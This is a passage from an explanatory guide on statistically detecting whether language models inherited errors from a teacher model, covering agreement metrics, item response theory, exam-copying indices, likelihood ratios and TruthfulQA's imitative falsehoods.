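Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two benchmarks from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that distillation would not distort the result. This precaution is only partly effective, since developers often train on text from other companies' models. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, including in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to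 MMLU.

The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. For example, the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had a CAPA of 0.04, and the instruction-tuned versions had 0.17. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. If much of that data came from one teacher model, the tuned models could have inherited that teacher's errors.

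But instruction tuning might also raise CAPA by making models more confident. If two identical models give 60 percent probability to the right answer and 40 percent to the same wrong answer on every four-option question, they score only 0.18, because CAPA treats each answer as a separate random draw. An investigator looking for copied answers should therefore also calculate CAPA from each model's top answer alone, which Goel and colleagues allow for.

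Difficulty can produce a similar score. If each question in the two-difficulty example has four options, and a model that gets a question wrong picks one of the wrong options at random, the two independent models have a CAPA of 0.17 based on their top answers.

Faulty answer keys could also help explain why agreement rises with accuracy. In the earlier example with 30 wrong keys among 1,000 questions, two independent models that are 60 percent accurate would give the same answer on 36 percent of their shared failures. That figure would rise to 50 percent at 80 percent accuracy and 89 percent at 95 percent accuracy. The HELM questions come from MMLU, one of the benchmarks in which audits found errors. Greater agreement among accurate models is therefore weak evidence of copying, especially if nobody has fixed or removed the faulty questions.

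### Item response theory

Real questions don't fall neatly into an easy half and a hard half. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form with varying difficulty,

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if model $j$ gets question $i$ right. The model's ability is $\theta_j$, and $d_i$ sets the difficulty of the question, with lower values for harder questions. The discrimination $a_i$ controls how much ability matters on that question. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

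For instance, if $a_i$ is 1 and a model's ability is 0, a $d_i$ of 1.645 gives the 95 percent success rate on the easy questions above, and a $d_i$ of −0.126 gives the 45 percent rate on the hard ones. A stronger model with an ability of 0.5 would get 98.4 percent of the easy questions right and 64.6 percent of the hard ones.

Multiplying the two models' predicted chances of failing each question, then adding the products across all questions, gives the expected number of shared failures. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) measure excess agreement through residuals. A residual is the actual result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the predicted chance of success. They subtract each model's average residual and then correlate the residuals of each pair of models. A positive correlation means the two models succeed and fail together more often than their abilities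 and the questions' difficulty predict.

This method gives more weight to surprising failures. If both models fail on a question with a predicted success rate of 95 percent, the product of their residuals is $(-0.95)^2$, or about 0.90. If the predicted rate is 45 percent, the product is about 0.20. A shared failure on the easier question therefore adds over four times as much to the correlation.

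### What happened when researchers added difficulty

Jo and colleagues applied four null models to the answers of 72 language models on HELM and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Two were the baselines from Kim and colleagues and from Goel and colleagues. The third was an item response model that gave every question the same difficulty, and the fourth let difficulty vary between questions. Under the first three, the language models appeared to agree far more than expected. Under the fourth, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some pairs went from a strongly positive correlation to a slightly negative one.

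In the main analysis, Jo and colleagues treated each option as a separate item, so a model could succeed either by choosing the right option or by rejecting a wrong one. This lets the null model account for both hard questions and wrong options that attract most models. They got similar results when they treated each question as a single item.

Goel and colleagues had earlier concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. They sorted questions by the percentage of models that got them right and found roughly the same average similarity at every level, with a slight increase on the hardest questions. This need not conflict with Jo and colleagues' result, because Goel and colleagues were testing whether difficulty explained why similarity rises with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues asked how much similarity there was in the first place. A separate problem is that both groups measured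 difficulty using the same models they were studying.

Estimating each question's difficulty only from the answers of the models being compared can hide a link between them. With two equally able models, a question that both fail gets an estimated success rate of 0 percent, and one that both get right gets 100 percent, so both models' residuals are zero on these questions. A question that only one gets right gets an estimate of 50 percent, which leaves one model with a residual of 0.5 and the other with −0.5. The residual correlation is therefore −1, even if one model is a near-copy of the other. The effect is much weaker with many models, but it may help explain why some of Jo and colleagues' correlations were slightly negative.

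Jo and colleagues showed the same effect in a second experiment, where they trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and were likely to make similar mistakes. When they estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the correlations between the forests looked like noise. As they added other types of model, the forests' similarity began to show. The same thing happened on HELM when they started with OpenAI's models and added those of other companies.

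When given only similar models, the method rated many questions as either very easy or very hard. A more varied group disagrees more, which makes it harder to attribute every shared result to difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that estimates of difficulty and ability become more stable as models and questions become more varied.

The last step of the income experiment added 25 artificial models whose results had nothing to do with the questions. This is useful as a demonstration, but an investigator should not copy it. Random results make the questions look more equal in difficulty, so adding them can bring back the false excess agreement that the adjustment for difficulty was supposed to remove.

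### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues prove that adding features beyond difficulty can always make the null model fit the data well. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model makes the models' results independent of one another once it accounts for the type of question.

The proof defines a type of question for each possible combination of results. With two models, there are four types: both succeed, both fail, only the first succeeds, and only the second succeeds. On a question of the "both fail" type, each model is certain to fail, so no excess agreement remains. With $m$ models, $2^m$ types are enough.

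Suppose that two models in the two-difficulty example share 200 failures out of 1,000 questions, while still getting 300 wrong each. The excess depends entirely on the null model:

| Null model | Expected shared failures | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 90 | 110 |
| Accuracy and difficulty | 152.5 | 47.5 |
| A type of question for every combination of results | 200 | 0 |

The last null model would give an excess of zero for any pair, even a teacher and a student that had copied every answer, so a good fit does not prove that the models are unrelated.

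Researchers usually add features by giving each model several abilities instead of one, with questions that draw on them in different proportions. Jo and colleagues tried between 1 and 64 abilities on both leaderboards. As the number rose, the unexplained correlations approached zero.

With just two dimensions, the extra flexibility separated the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard into two distinct clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy. The clusters lined up better with who had contributed the models, which family they belonged to and how they had been developed. An analysis of accuracy by type of question did not support the idea that one cluster was better at mathematics and the other at reading.

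Jo and colleagues concluded that the null model for this leaderboard should leave out the second dimension, because including it would explain away the similarity they were trying to detect. They took the agreement that remained under the one-dimensional model as evidence of real similarity between models. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how the similarity arose, because models with a common origin may share weights or human-written training data as well as a teacher.

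HELM gave a less informative result. Its models fell almost on a single line that followed overall accuracy, which could mean either that they were independent once ability and difficulty were taken into account, or that they were all so similar that their similarity would not show up in the data. Jo and colleagues could not tell which, and more questions of the same kind would not settle it. They suggest adding more varied models, such as openly available ones.

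### Measuring difficulty without the suspected models

An investigator can avoid much of this problem by measuring difficulty without the suspected teacher and student. The usual way is to fit the item response model to the answers of unrelated models, fix the resulting $a_i$ and $d_i$, and then estimate only the abilities of those two models. A question then counts as hard only if the unrelated models also tend to get it wrong.

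The measurement also has to be precise enough. Suppose that the investigator rates each question by the proportion of $n$ unrelated models that fail on it, and uses that proportion in a linear adjustment. If the unrelated models find the same questions hard and are otherwise independent, the adjustment removes the following fraction of the agreement due to difficulty:

$$\frac{V}{V+W/n}$$

$V$ is the variance in difficulty between questions, and $W$ is the average variance of a single model's result on a question. In the two-difficulty example, $V$ is 0.0625 and $W$ is 0.1475. Three models would remove 56 percent of the false excess, ten would remove 81 percent and thirty would remove 93 percent. Models that make the same mistakes provide less information than an equal number of models whose mistakes are independent, which is one reason to choose comparison models by ancestry.

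Human answers are another source, and they can't reflect errors inherited from a model unless people used a chatbot. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, collected three human answers to each of 200 Dutch puzzles. Each puzzle gives clues to three meanings of a single word. For example, the clues for *advocaat* are about a football coach, a drink and a lawyer. Nobody solved 43 of the puzzles, and all three people solved 57.

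Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. GPT-4o failed on 68 percent of those that nobody solved and 22 percent of those that all three people solved. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 69 and 21 percent. Given their overall accuracy, both models would be expected to fail on 17.8 percent of the puzzles if their failures were independent. If their failures were independent only among puzzles solved by the same number of people, the expected figure would be 20.9 percent. The higher figure corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.13, even with no influence between the models.

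The real effect of difficulty is probably larger, because three people's answers are only a rough measure of how hard a puzzle is. If half of all people can solve a puzzle, three people will all fail to solve it one time in eight, so the group that nobody solved includes some puzzles of medium difficulty.

Models and people also find different things hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles that all three people missed, and van Noord and Voors found no single reason for this. Some weak models did badly throughout, largely regardless of how people did. Mistral 7B solved 3.5 percent of the puzzles that none of the three people solved and 8.2 percent of those that all three solved. Adjusting for human difficulty can therefore leave a false excess of agreement on questions that are easy for people but hard for models in general.

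Unrelated models are a better guide to what is hard for models, but their independence from the suspects is harder to confirm. Using both measures makes sense where possible. If two models still agree too much after either adjustment, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. If the excess disappears only when the investigator uses models to measure difficulty, the questions may be hard for models in general, or the supposedly unrelated models may have learned from the same teacher as the suspects.

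### The danger of adjusting for inheritance itself

That second possibility is over-adjustment, which means removing part of an effect by controlling for one of its consequences. An inherited error makes a question look harder because every student that inherits the error gets the question wrong. If those students' answers are used to estimate the question's difficulty, the null model will attribute the inherited error to difficulty.

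Suppose that a teacher model gets a question wrong, while models that have not learned from it fail on that question 10 percent of the time. An investigator estimates the question's difficulty from ten other models, not realising that six of them inherited the teacher's error. On average, 6.4 of the ten will fail. At the true rate of 10 percent, two independent models would both fail 1 percent of the time, but at the estimated rate of 64 percent they would both fail 41 percent of the time, so a shared failure that should be surprising looks ordinary. Leaving the suspected pair out of the estimate does not prevent this, because the models still in it include six that inherited the error.

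Adjusting for accuracy alone can still over-adjust, because inherited errors lower the student's score. If a teacher and a student each get 20 percent of the questions wrong, independently of each other, they both fail on 4 percent. If training on the teacher's text then makes the student copy half of the teacher's mistakes, the student gets 28 percent wrong, and both fail on 12 percent. Inheritance has added 8 percentage points of shared failures. But the accuracy-only null model uses the student's new error rate, so it predicts 0.2 × 0.28 = 5.6 percent. That leaves an excess of 6.4 points, a fifth less than inheritance added.

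Adjusting for skill in particular subjects can remove much more of the inherited agreement. If a student learned most of its chemistry from a teacher that is bad at chemistry, the student will probably inherit that weakness, and controlling for their chemistry scores would hide this. But if two unrelated models are bad at chemistry because the subject is rare in human writing, not controlling for their scores would make them look linked. The scores alone can't show which explanation is true. A reference checkpoint of the student that wasn't trained on the teacher's text could help, because the teacher can't have affected its chemistry score.

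Jo and colleagues recommend choosing null models based on a theory of what should count as ordinary agreement, not on how well they fit the data. They also advise comparing the results under every reasonable null model and looking for the cause of any differences. When inheritance is suspected, the main null model should include accuracy and independently measured difficulty, but not model family or developer. Subject scores can be added in a separate analysis. If the excess agreement disappears only in that analysis, the investigator should report both results, because the two models may just be weak in the same subject.

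## Compare which wrong answers the models gave

Two models can give different wrong answers even when they fail on the same questions far more often than accuracy and difficulty predict. The next check is to compare their wrong answers, because a match on a rare wrong answer is much stronger evidence of inheritance than a match on a common one.

### Why one wrong option can attract most models

Difficulty determines how often both models fail, but it doesn't determine which wrong answer they choose. Let $w_t$ be the probability that a model picks wrong option $t$, given that it errs. If two models err independently, the probability that their wrong answers match is

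$$\sum_t w_t^2$$

If two models independently get a ten-option question wrong, and all nine distractors are equally tempting, the chance that they choose the same wrong answer is 1/9, or 11 percent. If one distractor draws 80 percent of the errors and the other eight share the rest equally, the chance is 64.5 percent. The two questions could be equally hard, so a null model that predicts only whether answers are right or wrong, as item response theory usually does, would make the same prediction for both.

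Models sometimes prefer one option almost regardless of the question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages they were about, and put each one to GPT-4o 1,200 times with its three options in random order. On three of the nine, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. When Bradley removed the question too and left only the options, GPT-4o sometimes still preferred the same one. An investigator can run this options-only test on any suspicious match. If unrelated models also pick the wrong option without seeing the question, the option's wording probably explains the match.

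Bradley then looked at the answers of 37 models to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Every model missed the same 160 of its more than 12,000 questions, and each of these 160 had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 22.6 percent of the models by Bradley's approximate formula, or about 19 percent (seven models) by a direct calculation. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 22.6 and 100 percent across the questions, which implies an average of about 60 percent.

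That average probably overstates how concentrated errors usually are, because a question that all 37 models got wrong is more likely than most to contain a trap or have a wrong answer key. On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 models gave the same answer. Six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option, so the strongest agreement in the study came mostly from faulty questions that the first check should remove.

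Matching wrong answers carry some information about where models come from. When Bradley grouped the models by how often each pair matched, Anthropic's models formed one cluster and most of Meta's Llama models another. But Llama 3 70B Instruct stood apart from every other model, including the base version of Llama 3 70B, so a low match rate doesn't rule out a close relationship.

The proverb benchmark *ADAGE* gives a more recent measurement, from 14 models. For each question that several models missed, it calculates the share of wrong answers that fell on the most popular of three distractors. It then compares the average with 33 percent, the share each distractor would get if errors were spread evenly. This baseline is too low because when only a few models err, one distractor will usually get more than a third of the errors by chance, just as ten coin tosses usually give more of one side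 than the other.

The models' accuracy scores show roughly how many of them missed a typical question, and that number gives a fairer baseline:

| Language | Models wrong on a typical question | Share on the top distractor if chosen at random | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6 of 14 | 54% | 65% |
| Japanese | 4 of 14 | 59% | 62% |
| Amharic | 10 of 14 | 49% | 53% |

The Arabic result still shows clear convergence. The other two are close to chance, and the true baselines are probably a little higher than those in the table because the number of models that answer wrongly varies between questions. In Amharic, even large models strongly favoured certain answer letters, so a shared preference for a letter could explain the small excess over chance.

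### How exam investigators test for copying

People who investigate exam cheating have faced the same problem for decades. Two students who sat next to each other gave many identical answers, including some mistakes that half the class made. Investigators usually estimate how often other test-takers choose each option, then test whether the two students match more often than expected from those rates.

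The index that Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, describes starts with each student's chance of answering each question correctly. If a proportion $r_i$ of the class got question $i$ right, the estimate for student $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ji}=\big(1-(1-r_i)^{a_j}\big)^{1/a_j}$$

An average student has an $a_j$ of 1, which makes the estimate equal to $r_i$. Better students have higher values. With an $a_j$ of 2, for example, a student has an 87 percent chance of correctly answering a question that half the class got right. The program picks the $a_j$ that makes the student's average estimate equal their actual score.

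The next step uses the whole class's wrong answers to estimate $w_{ti}$, the probability that a student who gets question $i$ wrong picks wrong option $t$. Students $j$ and $k$ can match by both being right or by both choosing the same wrong option, so their probability of matching on the question is

$$\hat m_{jki}=\hat p_{ji}\hat p_{ki}+(1-\hat p_{ji})(1-\hat p_{ki})\sum_t \hat w_{ti}^2$$

Adding these probabilities across all questions gives the expected number of matches, $\mu$. Adding $\hat m_{jki}(1-\hat m_{jki})$ gives the variance, $\sigma^2$. If the pair actually has $M$ matches, then

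$$Z=\frac{M-\tfrac12-\mu}{\sigma}$$

measures how far above expectation they are, in standard deviations. The half is a standard correction for treating a whole number as if it could take any value.

In one class of 348 students, two students gave identical answers to 47 of 50 questions. The expected number was 25.96 and the standard deviation 3.30, so $Z$ is about 6.2. A slower, exact calculation gave a probability of about 7 in a trillion for so many matches. Wesolowsky multiplied this by 60,378, the number of possible pairs, because the program had compared them all, and got about 4 in 10 million. The program flagged six pairs in this class, and the two students in each pair had sat next to each other, according to the seating plan.

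The multiplication matters most when nobody suspected the pair beforehand. A $Z$ of 3 is strong evidence against two students an invigilator had already reported. But a class of 400 has 79,800 pairs, and about 100 of them would exceed 3 by chance. The 349 models that Kim and colleagues compared on the Hugging Face leaderboard form 60,726 pairs, so searching such a leaderboard for suspicious pairs requires a similar correction.

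### What changes when the test-takers are models

Accused students most often say they studied together. Wesolowsky answers that many students study together but few of them sit side by side, so if joint study produced such close matches, the program would flag many pairs who sat apart. In 40 or more classes, it flagged one pair who took the exam in different rooms, which is about what chance would produce.

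Developers of language models have a much better version of this defence, because their models train on largely the same text and unrelated models often do give matching wrong answers. An investigator therefore has to estimate $w_{ti}$ from models that had access to the same human writing but not to the suspected teacher's output. Angoff (1972), in *The Development of Statistical Indices for Detecting Cheaters*, collected baseline data from pairs of SAT candidates who could not have copied from each other. Investigators can likewise test an index on pairs of models that could not have learned from each other or from a common teacher. If the index flags those pairs, its estimates are wrong.

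The comparison models also need to be about as capable as the suspected models. Wesolowsky assumes for simplicity that all students who answer wrongly find the same options tempting, but suggests that tempting options could be estimated separately for each quarter of the class. This refinement matters more for models. On ADAGE's Arabic questions, the distractors closest in meaning to the right answer drew more errors from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than random distractors did, by 16.2 percentage points. The 270-million-parameter version showed no such difference. Estimates from weak models would therefore make two strong models look suspicious merely for choosing the same tempting wrong answers.

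Other indices use different statistics but depend on the same estimates. One called omega, which the program *catcher* computes, takes the suspected source's answers as given and estimates how often someone of the suspected copier's ability would match them. This suits a case with a known teacher and a suspected student. Van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006) worked out the exact distribution of chance matches for a test of this kind, assuming a known model of how people answer. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2018) derives the most powerful test possible when the probability of each answer is known, and notes that in practice investigators have to estimate these probabilities. With language models, the choice of comparison models probably matters more than the choice of index.

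Wesolowsky's index counts matching right answers as well as wrong ones. For detecting inheritance, it makes more sense to count only the wrong ones, since a student model can learn a correct answer from almost anywhere. *A statistical test for detecting answer copying on multiple-choice tests* (2004) also uses only matching wrong answers, and warns that adding correct ones would make the statistical hypotheses improper. However, very accurate models give few wrong answers to compare, and Wesolowsky points out that no statistical method can detect a student who copies a perfect exam.

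Unlike a student, a model can answer the same question hundreds of times. Shuffling the options removes most of the effect of a preference for certain letters, and repetition shows how often each model gives each answer. A teacher model that chooses a distractor 51 percent of the time and one that chooses it 99 percent of the time may look the same after a single attempt. Repetition is not a substitute for adding comparison models, because a thousand answers from one model show only that model's preferences.

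### Weighing common and rare answers

A $Z$ score shows how surprising the total number of matches is, but it doesn't say how much each match contributes to the case for inheritance. The likelihood ratio from the first section does. If the student again copies the teacher's wrong answer half the time, a match on a shared failure has a ratio of $(0.5+0.5p)/p$, where $p$ is the share of unrelated models' wrong answers that are the same as the teacher's:

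| Share of unrelated models' errors that give this answer | Likelihood ratio for a match |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 50.5 |

It takes about 14 matches at 60 percent to equal one at 1 percent.

If both models fail the same question but give different wrong answers, that is evidence against inheritance. The student gives a different answer only if it didn't copy, so each such failure has a ratio of 0.5, whatever the value of $p$. Suppose a teacher and a student share 12 failures on unrelated subjects. They give the same wrong answer on nine and different ones on the other three. Eight of the matching answers are ones that unrelated models give 60 percent of the time, and the ninth is one that unrelated models give 1 percent of the time. The eight common matches multiply the odds of inheritance by 10, the rare one multiplies them by about 50, and the three differences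 divide them by 8. The overall ratio is about 63. Leaving out the three differences would raise it to about 500.

The result also depends on the assumed rate of copying. In the same example, the ratio would be about 13 if the student copied a tenth of the time, and about 4 if it copied nine-tenths of the time, because three different answers would then be hard to explain. Looking at the answers first and then choosing the rate that gives the largest ratio would exaggerate the evidence. It is better to fix a range of rates in advance and report the result for each.

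Rare answers are the strongest evidence, but their frequency is the hardest to estimate. If 20 unrelated models give wrong answers and none matches the teacher's, the true match rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which would make the ratio only 4. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 independent wrong answers without a match, more than most investigators could collect for one question. They can pool similar questions to estimate how often unrelated models give the same unusual answer, but the result is an average, and the question at issue may contain a trap that the others don't.

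### Why related questions count for less

Ratios can be multiplied only if the matches are independent under each explanation, and matches on related questions are not. Suppose a teacher model has learned that a company was founded in 1987 instead of 1978, and a benchmark asks for the company's founding year, its age in 2020 and its founding decade. If 1987 makes up 1 percent of unrelated models' wrong answers to the first question, a match there has a ratio of 50.5. Multiplying three such ratios would give nearly 129,000, even though all three errors follow from the same wrong date.

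But a model that believes the company began in 1987 will probably get the other two questions wrong in the same way, wherever it learned the date. The correct calculation for two matches is

$$\text{ratio}_{1,2}=\text{ratio}_1\times\frac{P(\text{match}_2\mid\text{match}_1,\ \text{inherited})}{P(\text{match}_2\mid\text{match}_1,\ \text{not inherited})}$$

Suppose a model with the wrong year also gets the age wrong in the same way nine times in ten under either explanation. The second factor is then 1, so the second question doesn't help decide between the explanations, and neither does the third. Questions can also be related through a skill instead of a fact. If two models both misread questions with a double negative, their errors on ten such questions mostly reflect one weakness.

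The simplest remedy is to group questions that rely on the same fact, source passage or type of reasoning, and count each group once. Correlation within groups also widens the uncertainty around an exam-copying index. If 40 questions come in groups of four, and matches within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the total is 2.5 times what the formula for independent questions gives. A $Z$ of 6 then falls to 3.8, and the 40 questions provide about as much evidence as 16 independent ones.

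### Invented dates and references

Multiple-choice questions limit how rare a wrong answer can be, but free-form questions don't. The most useful free-form answers are arbitrary errors, where nothing in the question or in human writing favors one wrong answer over another. A wrong birthday is the standard example.

Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why models should fail on rare facts of this kind. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should give false answers for at least about 20 percent of birthdays after pretraining. This assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often things occur in the data. Knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help, because there is no pattern to learn. Two models trained on similar text will have seen many of the same facts only once, so they should fail on many of the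 same facts.

The theorem only covers how often models err, but we can reasonably infer that their wrong answers will usually differ, since the data contain no common wrong answer for them to learn. If each model spread its wrong guesses evenly over the 364 wrong dates, two models' wrong birthdays would match 0.27 percent of the time. If 1 January instead made up a tenth of each model's wrong answers, with the rest spread evenly, they would match 1.2 percent of the time, and about four in five of the matches would be on 1 January.

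Invented references have more of a pattern. The three false titles for Kalai's dissertation all sounded like work on algorithms or machine learning. ChatGPT dated it to 2002, DeepSeek to 2005 and Llama to 2007, but the correct year was 2001. If two models agreed only on the subject, that would show little beyond both having information about Kalai's field. If about 12 years were equally plausible, a matching year would have a ratio of 6.5. The same false ten-word title from two models would be far harder to explain without a common source.

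Even if none of the student model's made-up answers match its teacher's, the student may still have learned from it to guess confidently, without learning the teacher's particular guesses.

### When models agree about things that don't exist

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that models invent different answers. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from four families write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion, and mark one option as correct. Other models then answered the questions without further information. Guessing would have picked the marked option 25 percent of the time, but the models chose it 54 percent of the time. In a second version, each model first wrote a paragraph explaining its concept and then a question based on that paragraph. The answering models chose the marked option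 86 percent of the time, even though they never saw the paragraph.

The models in this experiment had to recognise an answer, which is much easier than inventing the same one. A model that writes four options tends to leave clues to the one it considers right. In the second version, for most of the question-writing models, the option marked correct was the longest more than half the time. Some questions also make sense without the invented concept. One asked which factor does *not* help a story to resonate deeply with readers, according to a fictitious theory, and offered universal human experiences, archetypal themes, symbolic motifs and adherence to literary conventions. The marked answer was adherence to literary conventions, which is a sensible guess even without the theory.

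Simple clues don't explain the whole result. Three AI researchers who answered 340 of the questions did much worse than the models, and so did a rule that picked the option that was most predictable as text according to a model. The models picked up on something else, even in questions written by another company's model, although on questions written without a paragraph they did best when the author was the same model or a related one.

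Zhou and colleagues also tested older models. Most of those released before ChatGPT, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or barely above chance, while recent models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did well even without instruction tuning. They suggest that the ability comes from the pretraining data. Newer data contain more AI-written text, so inheritance through the web could be part of the reason. But the older models may have been too weak at multiple-choice questions in general to pick up the clues. There appears to be no published replication with newer models to help separate these explanations.

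For an investigator, the experiment is mainly a reason to be careful about $p$. Two models can agree about a nonexistent concept even if neither learned from the other. If unrelated models choose the marked option 86 percent of the time, a match has a ratio of only 1.08. A better test would remove the options and ask for something arbitrary, such as the year somebody supposedly named the concept.

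### Actions that a task doesn't require

The same reasoning applies to agents, which are models that act through software tools. Two agents that both cancel a customer's flight are only doing what the customer asked. It is more informative if both also look up the reservation a second time for no clear reason.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, separated required from optional tool use in simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. For each task, they treated a tool as required if every model that succeeded had used it, and as optional if only some had. They then counted how often two models both used or both skipped an optional tool. Including the required tools would have raised the agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other companies' models by an average of 12.2 percentage points, much as an easy or faulty question inflates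 agreement on a benchmark.

With reasoning switched on, the Chinese model Kimi K2 made the same optional choices as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 82.6 percent of cases, slightly more than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 did, at 81.0 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that Kimi K2 may have inherited Claude's habits. But Kimi K2's figure was only 70.2 percent without reasoning, a much larger difference than the one between the two models. The other companies' models also agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of the time, in 68.1 to 80.4 percent of cases.

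The definition of an optional tool can miss inherited habits. If every successful model had picked up the same needless habit from one teacher, the method would count it as required and leave it out. The measure also weights rare and common choices equally, although an unnecessary lookup that most unrelated agents make is no better evidence of inheritance than a shared choice of a tempting wrong answer.

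To test their measures on a known case, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out such tasks. They measured how its similarity to Claude changed, and compared this with its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had played no part in the training:

| Measure (scale of 0 to 1) | Change towards Claude, the teacher | Change towards DeepSeek R1 |
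|---|---|---|
| Optional tool choices | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| Habits between one action and the next | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| Use of one tool's output in later actions | +0.27 | +0.16 |
| Average of the three | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Similarity of the whole sequence of actions | +0.23 | +0.20 |

The last row shows why a control is needed. When whole sequences of actions were compared, the student's similarity to DeepSeek R1 rose almost as much as its similarity to its teacher, probably because the student had become better at the tasks. On the average of the three narrower measures, the student became more similar only to its teacher.

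The student's optional tool choices, the closest equivalent to an unusual wrong answer, became only 0.05 more like Claude's. They separated the teacher from the control mainly because they became less like DeepSeek R1's. Most of the rise in the average came from how the student reused tools' outputs, which also became more like DeepSeek R1's. The experiment, which had one student, one teacher and one control, shows that training on a teacher's actions can leave a directional trace. But the trace in optional choices was small, even though Yang and colleagues knew exactly where to look.

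## Check for falsehoods that people already repeat

The next check is whether each remaining match is a falsehood that people already repeat, since both models could have learned it from human writing. The evidence comes from surveys, old text and models trained only on old text.

### Learning a falsehood and failing to learn

When Lin and colleagues introduced the TruthfulQA benchmark in 2021, they distinguished two causes of false answers. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123. The right answer is 152,643, which GPT-3 missed because it had not learned multiplication well enough. GPT-3 also said that you will have seven years of bad luck if you smash a mirror. They call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer with high likelihood on the model's training text. A model that had learned its training text perfectly would still give it.

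Larger models should make fewer errors from failing to learn but more inherited errors. A larger model predicts its training text better, so it should get better at multiplication but also become more likely to repeat superstitions. Inherited errors also appear in the training text, while errors from failing to learn may have no source there. Kalai and colleagues show that failing to learn causes errors even when the training text contains no false statements.

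The definition of an imitative falsehood doesn't depend on who wrote the training text. If a teacher model's text repeats a false claim often enough that a student model learns it, the student's error is both an imitative falsehood and an inherited error. A popular falsehood is an imitative falsehood that people stated first.

### What TruthfulQA tested

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, from health to conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they thought some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on GPT-3. Models answered in their own words, and the researchers judged the answers by hand, counting "I have no comment" as truthful.

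Larger models were less truthful. The share of true answers fell from 37.0 percent for a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters to 20.4 percent for the one with 175 billion. In the GPT-Neo/J family, built by a different group, it fell from 43.6 to 26.8 percent.

Part of this fall occurred because small models often gave true but uninformative answers. As GPT-3 grew, the share of such answers fell from 22.8 to 2.2 percent, while the share that were both true and informative rose from 14.2 to 18.2 percent. Evasion can't explain the whole fall, though. In a multiple-choice version, which scored the probability each model assigned to the listed answers, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was still 12 percent less truthful than the smallest.

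Lin and colleagues ran three checks to see whether the questions exposed some weakness other than imitation, such as trouble with unusual syntax.

The first was transfer to another model family. They had filtered the questions against GPT-3 only, yet truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-Neo/J, which had different training data. The benchmark is therefore probably not just a collection of GPT-3's quirks. But the filtering did have some effect. On the unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models had almost the same average truth scores, 0.284 and 0.287 out of 1. The published averages imply scores of about 0.14 and 0.24 on the filtered questions. An investigator who picks questions because a suspected teacher fails them should expect a similar distortion.

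For the second check, TruthfulQA changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. GPT-3 said that fortune cookies originated in China, which is false, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on these matched controls, so the form of the questions did not cause their errors on the originals.

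The last check was to paraphrase the questions. GPT-3's answer was three seconds whether the question was how long a goldfish's memory is or how long a goldfish remembers something. Paraphrasing barely changed truthfulness scores across the benchmark, so the scores did not depend on exact wording.

Lin and colleagues admit that they could not rule out more "semantic" weaknesses. For example, GPT-3 answered that crossing paths with a black cat brings bad luck, but gave no comment when asked about a white cat. It may have learned the superstition as a fact, or it may have treated the first question as one about folklore. Changing the cat's colour removes both the superstition and the cue to folklore, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. Lin and colleagues also inferred, rather than measured, that the false answers were likely given the training text.

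### Why these checks cannot detect a teacher

Imagine that a teacher model generates text with the false claim that fortune cookies come from Lisbon, and two student models train on it. If an investigator filters questions against one student, the other will also get the fortune cookie question wrong. Both will still answer "Lisbon" when the question is rephrased, and both will get the chocolate chip question right. The error passes all three checks even though no person made the claim.

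The checks test whether a model learned a falsehood from text, and text from a teacher model has the same effect as text from people. This hardly mattered in 2021, when models had written very little of the web, but developers now routinely train on other models' output.

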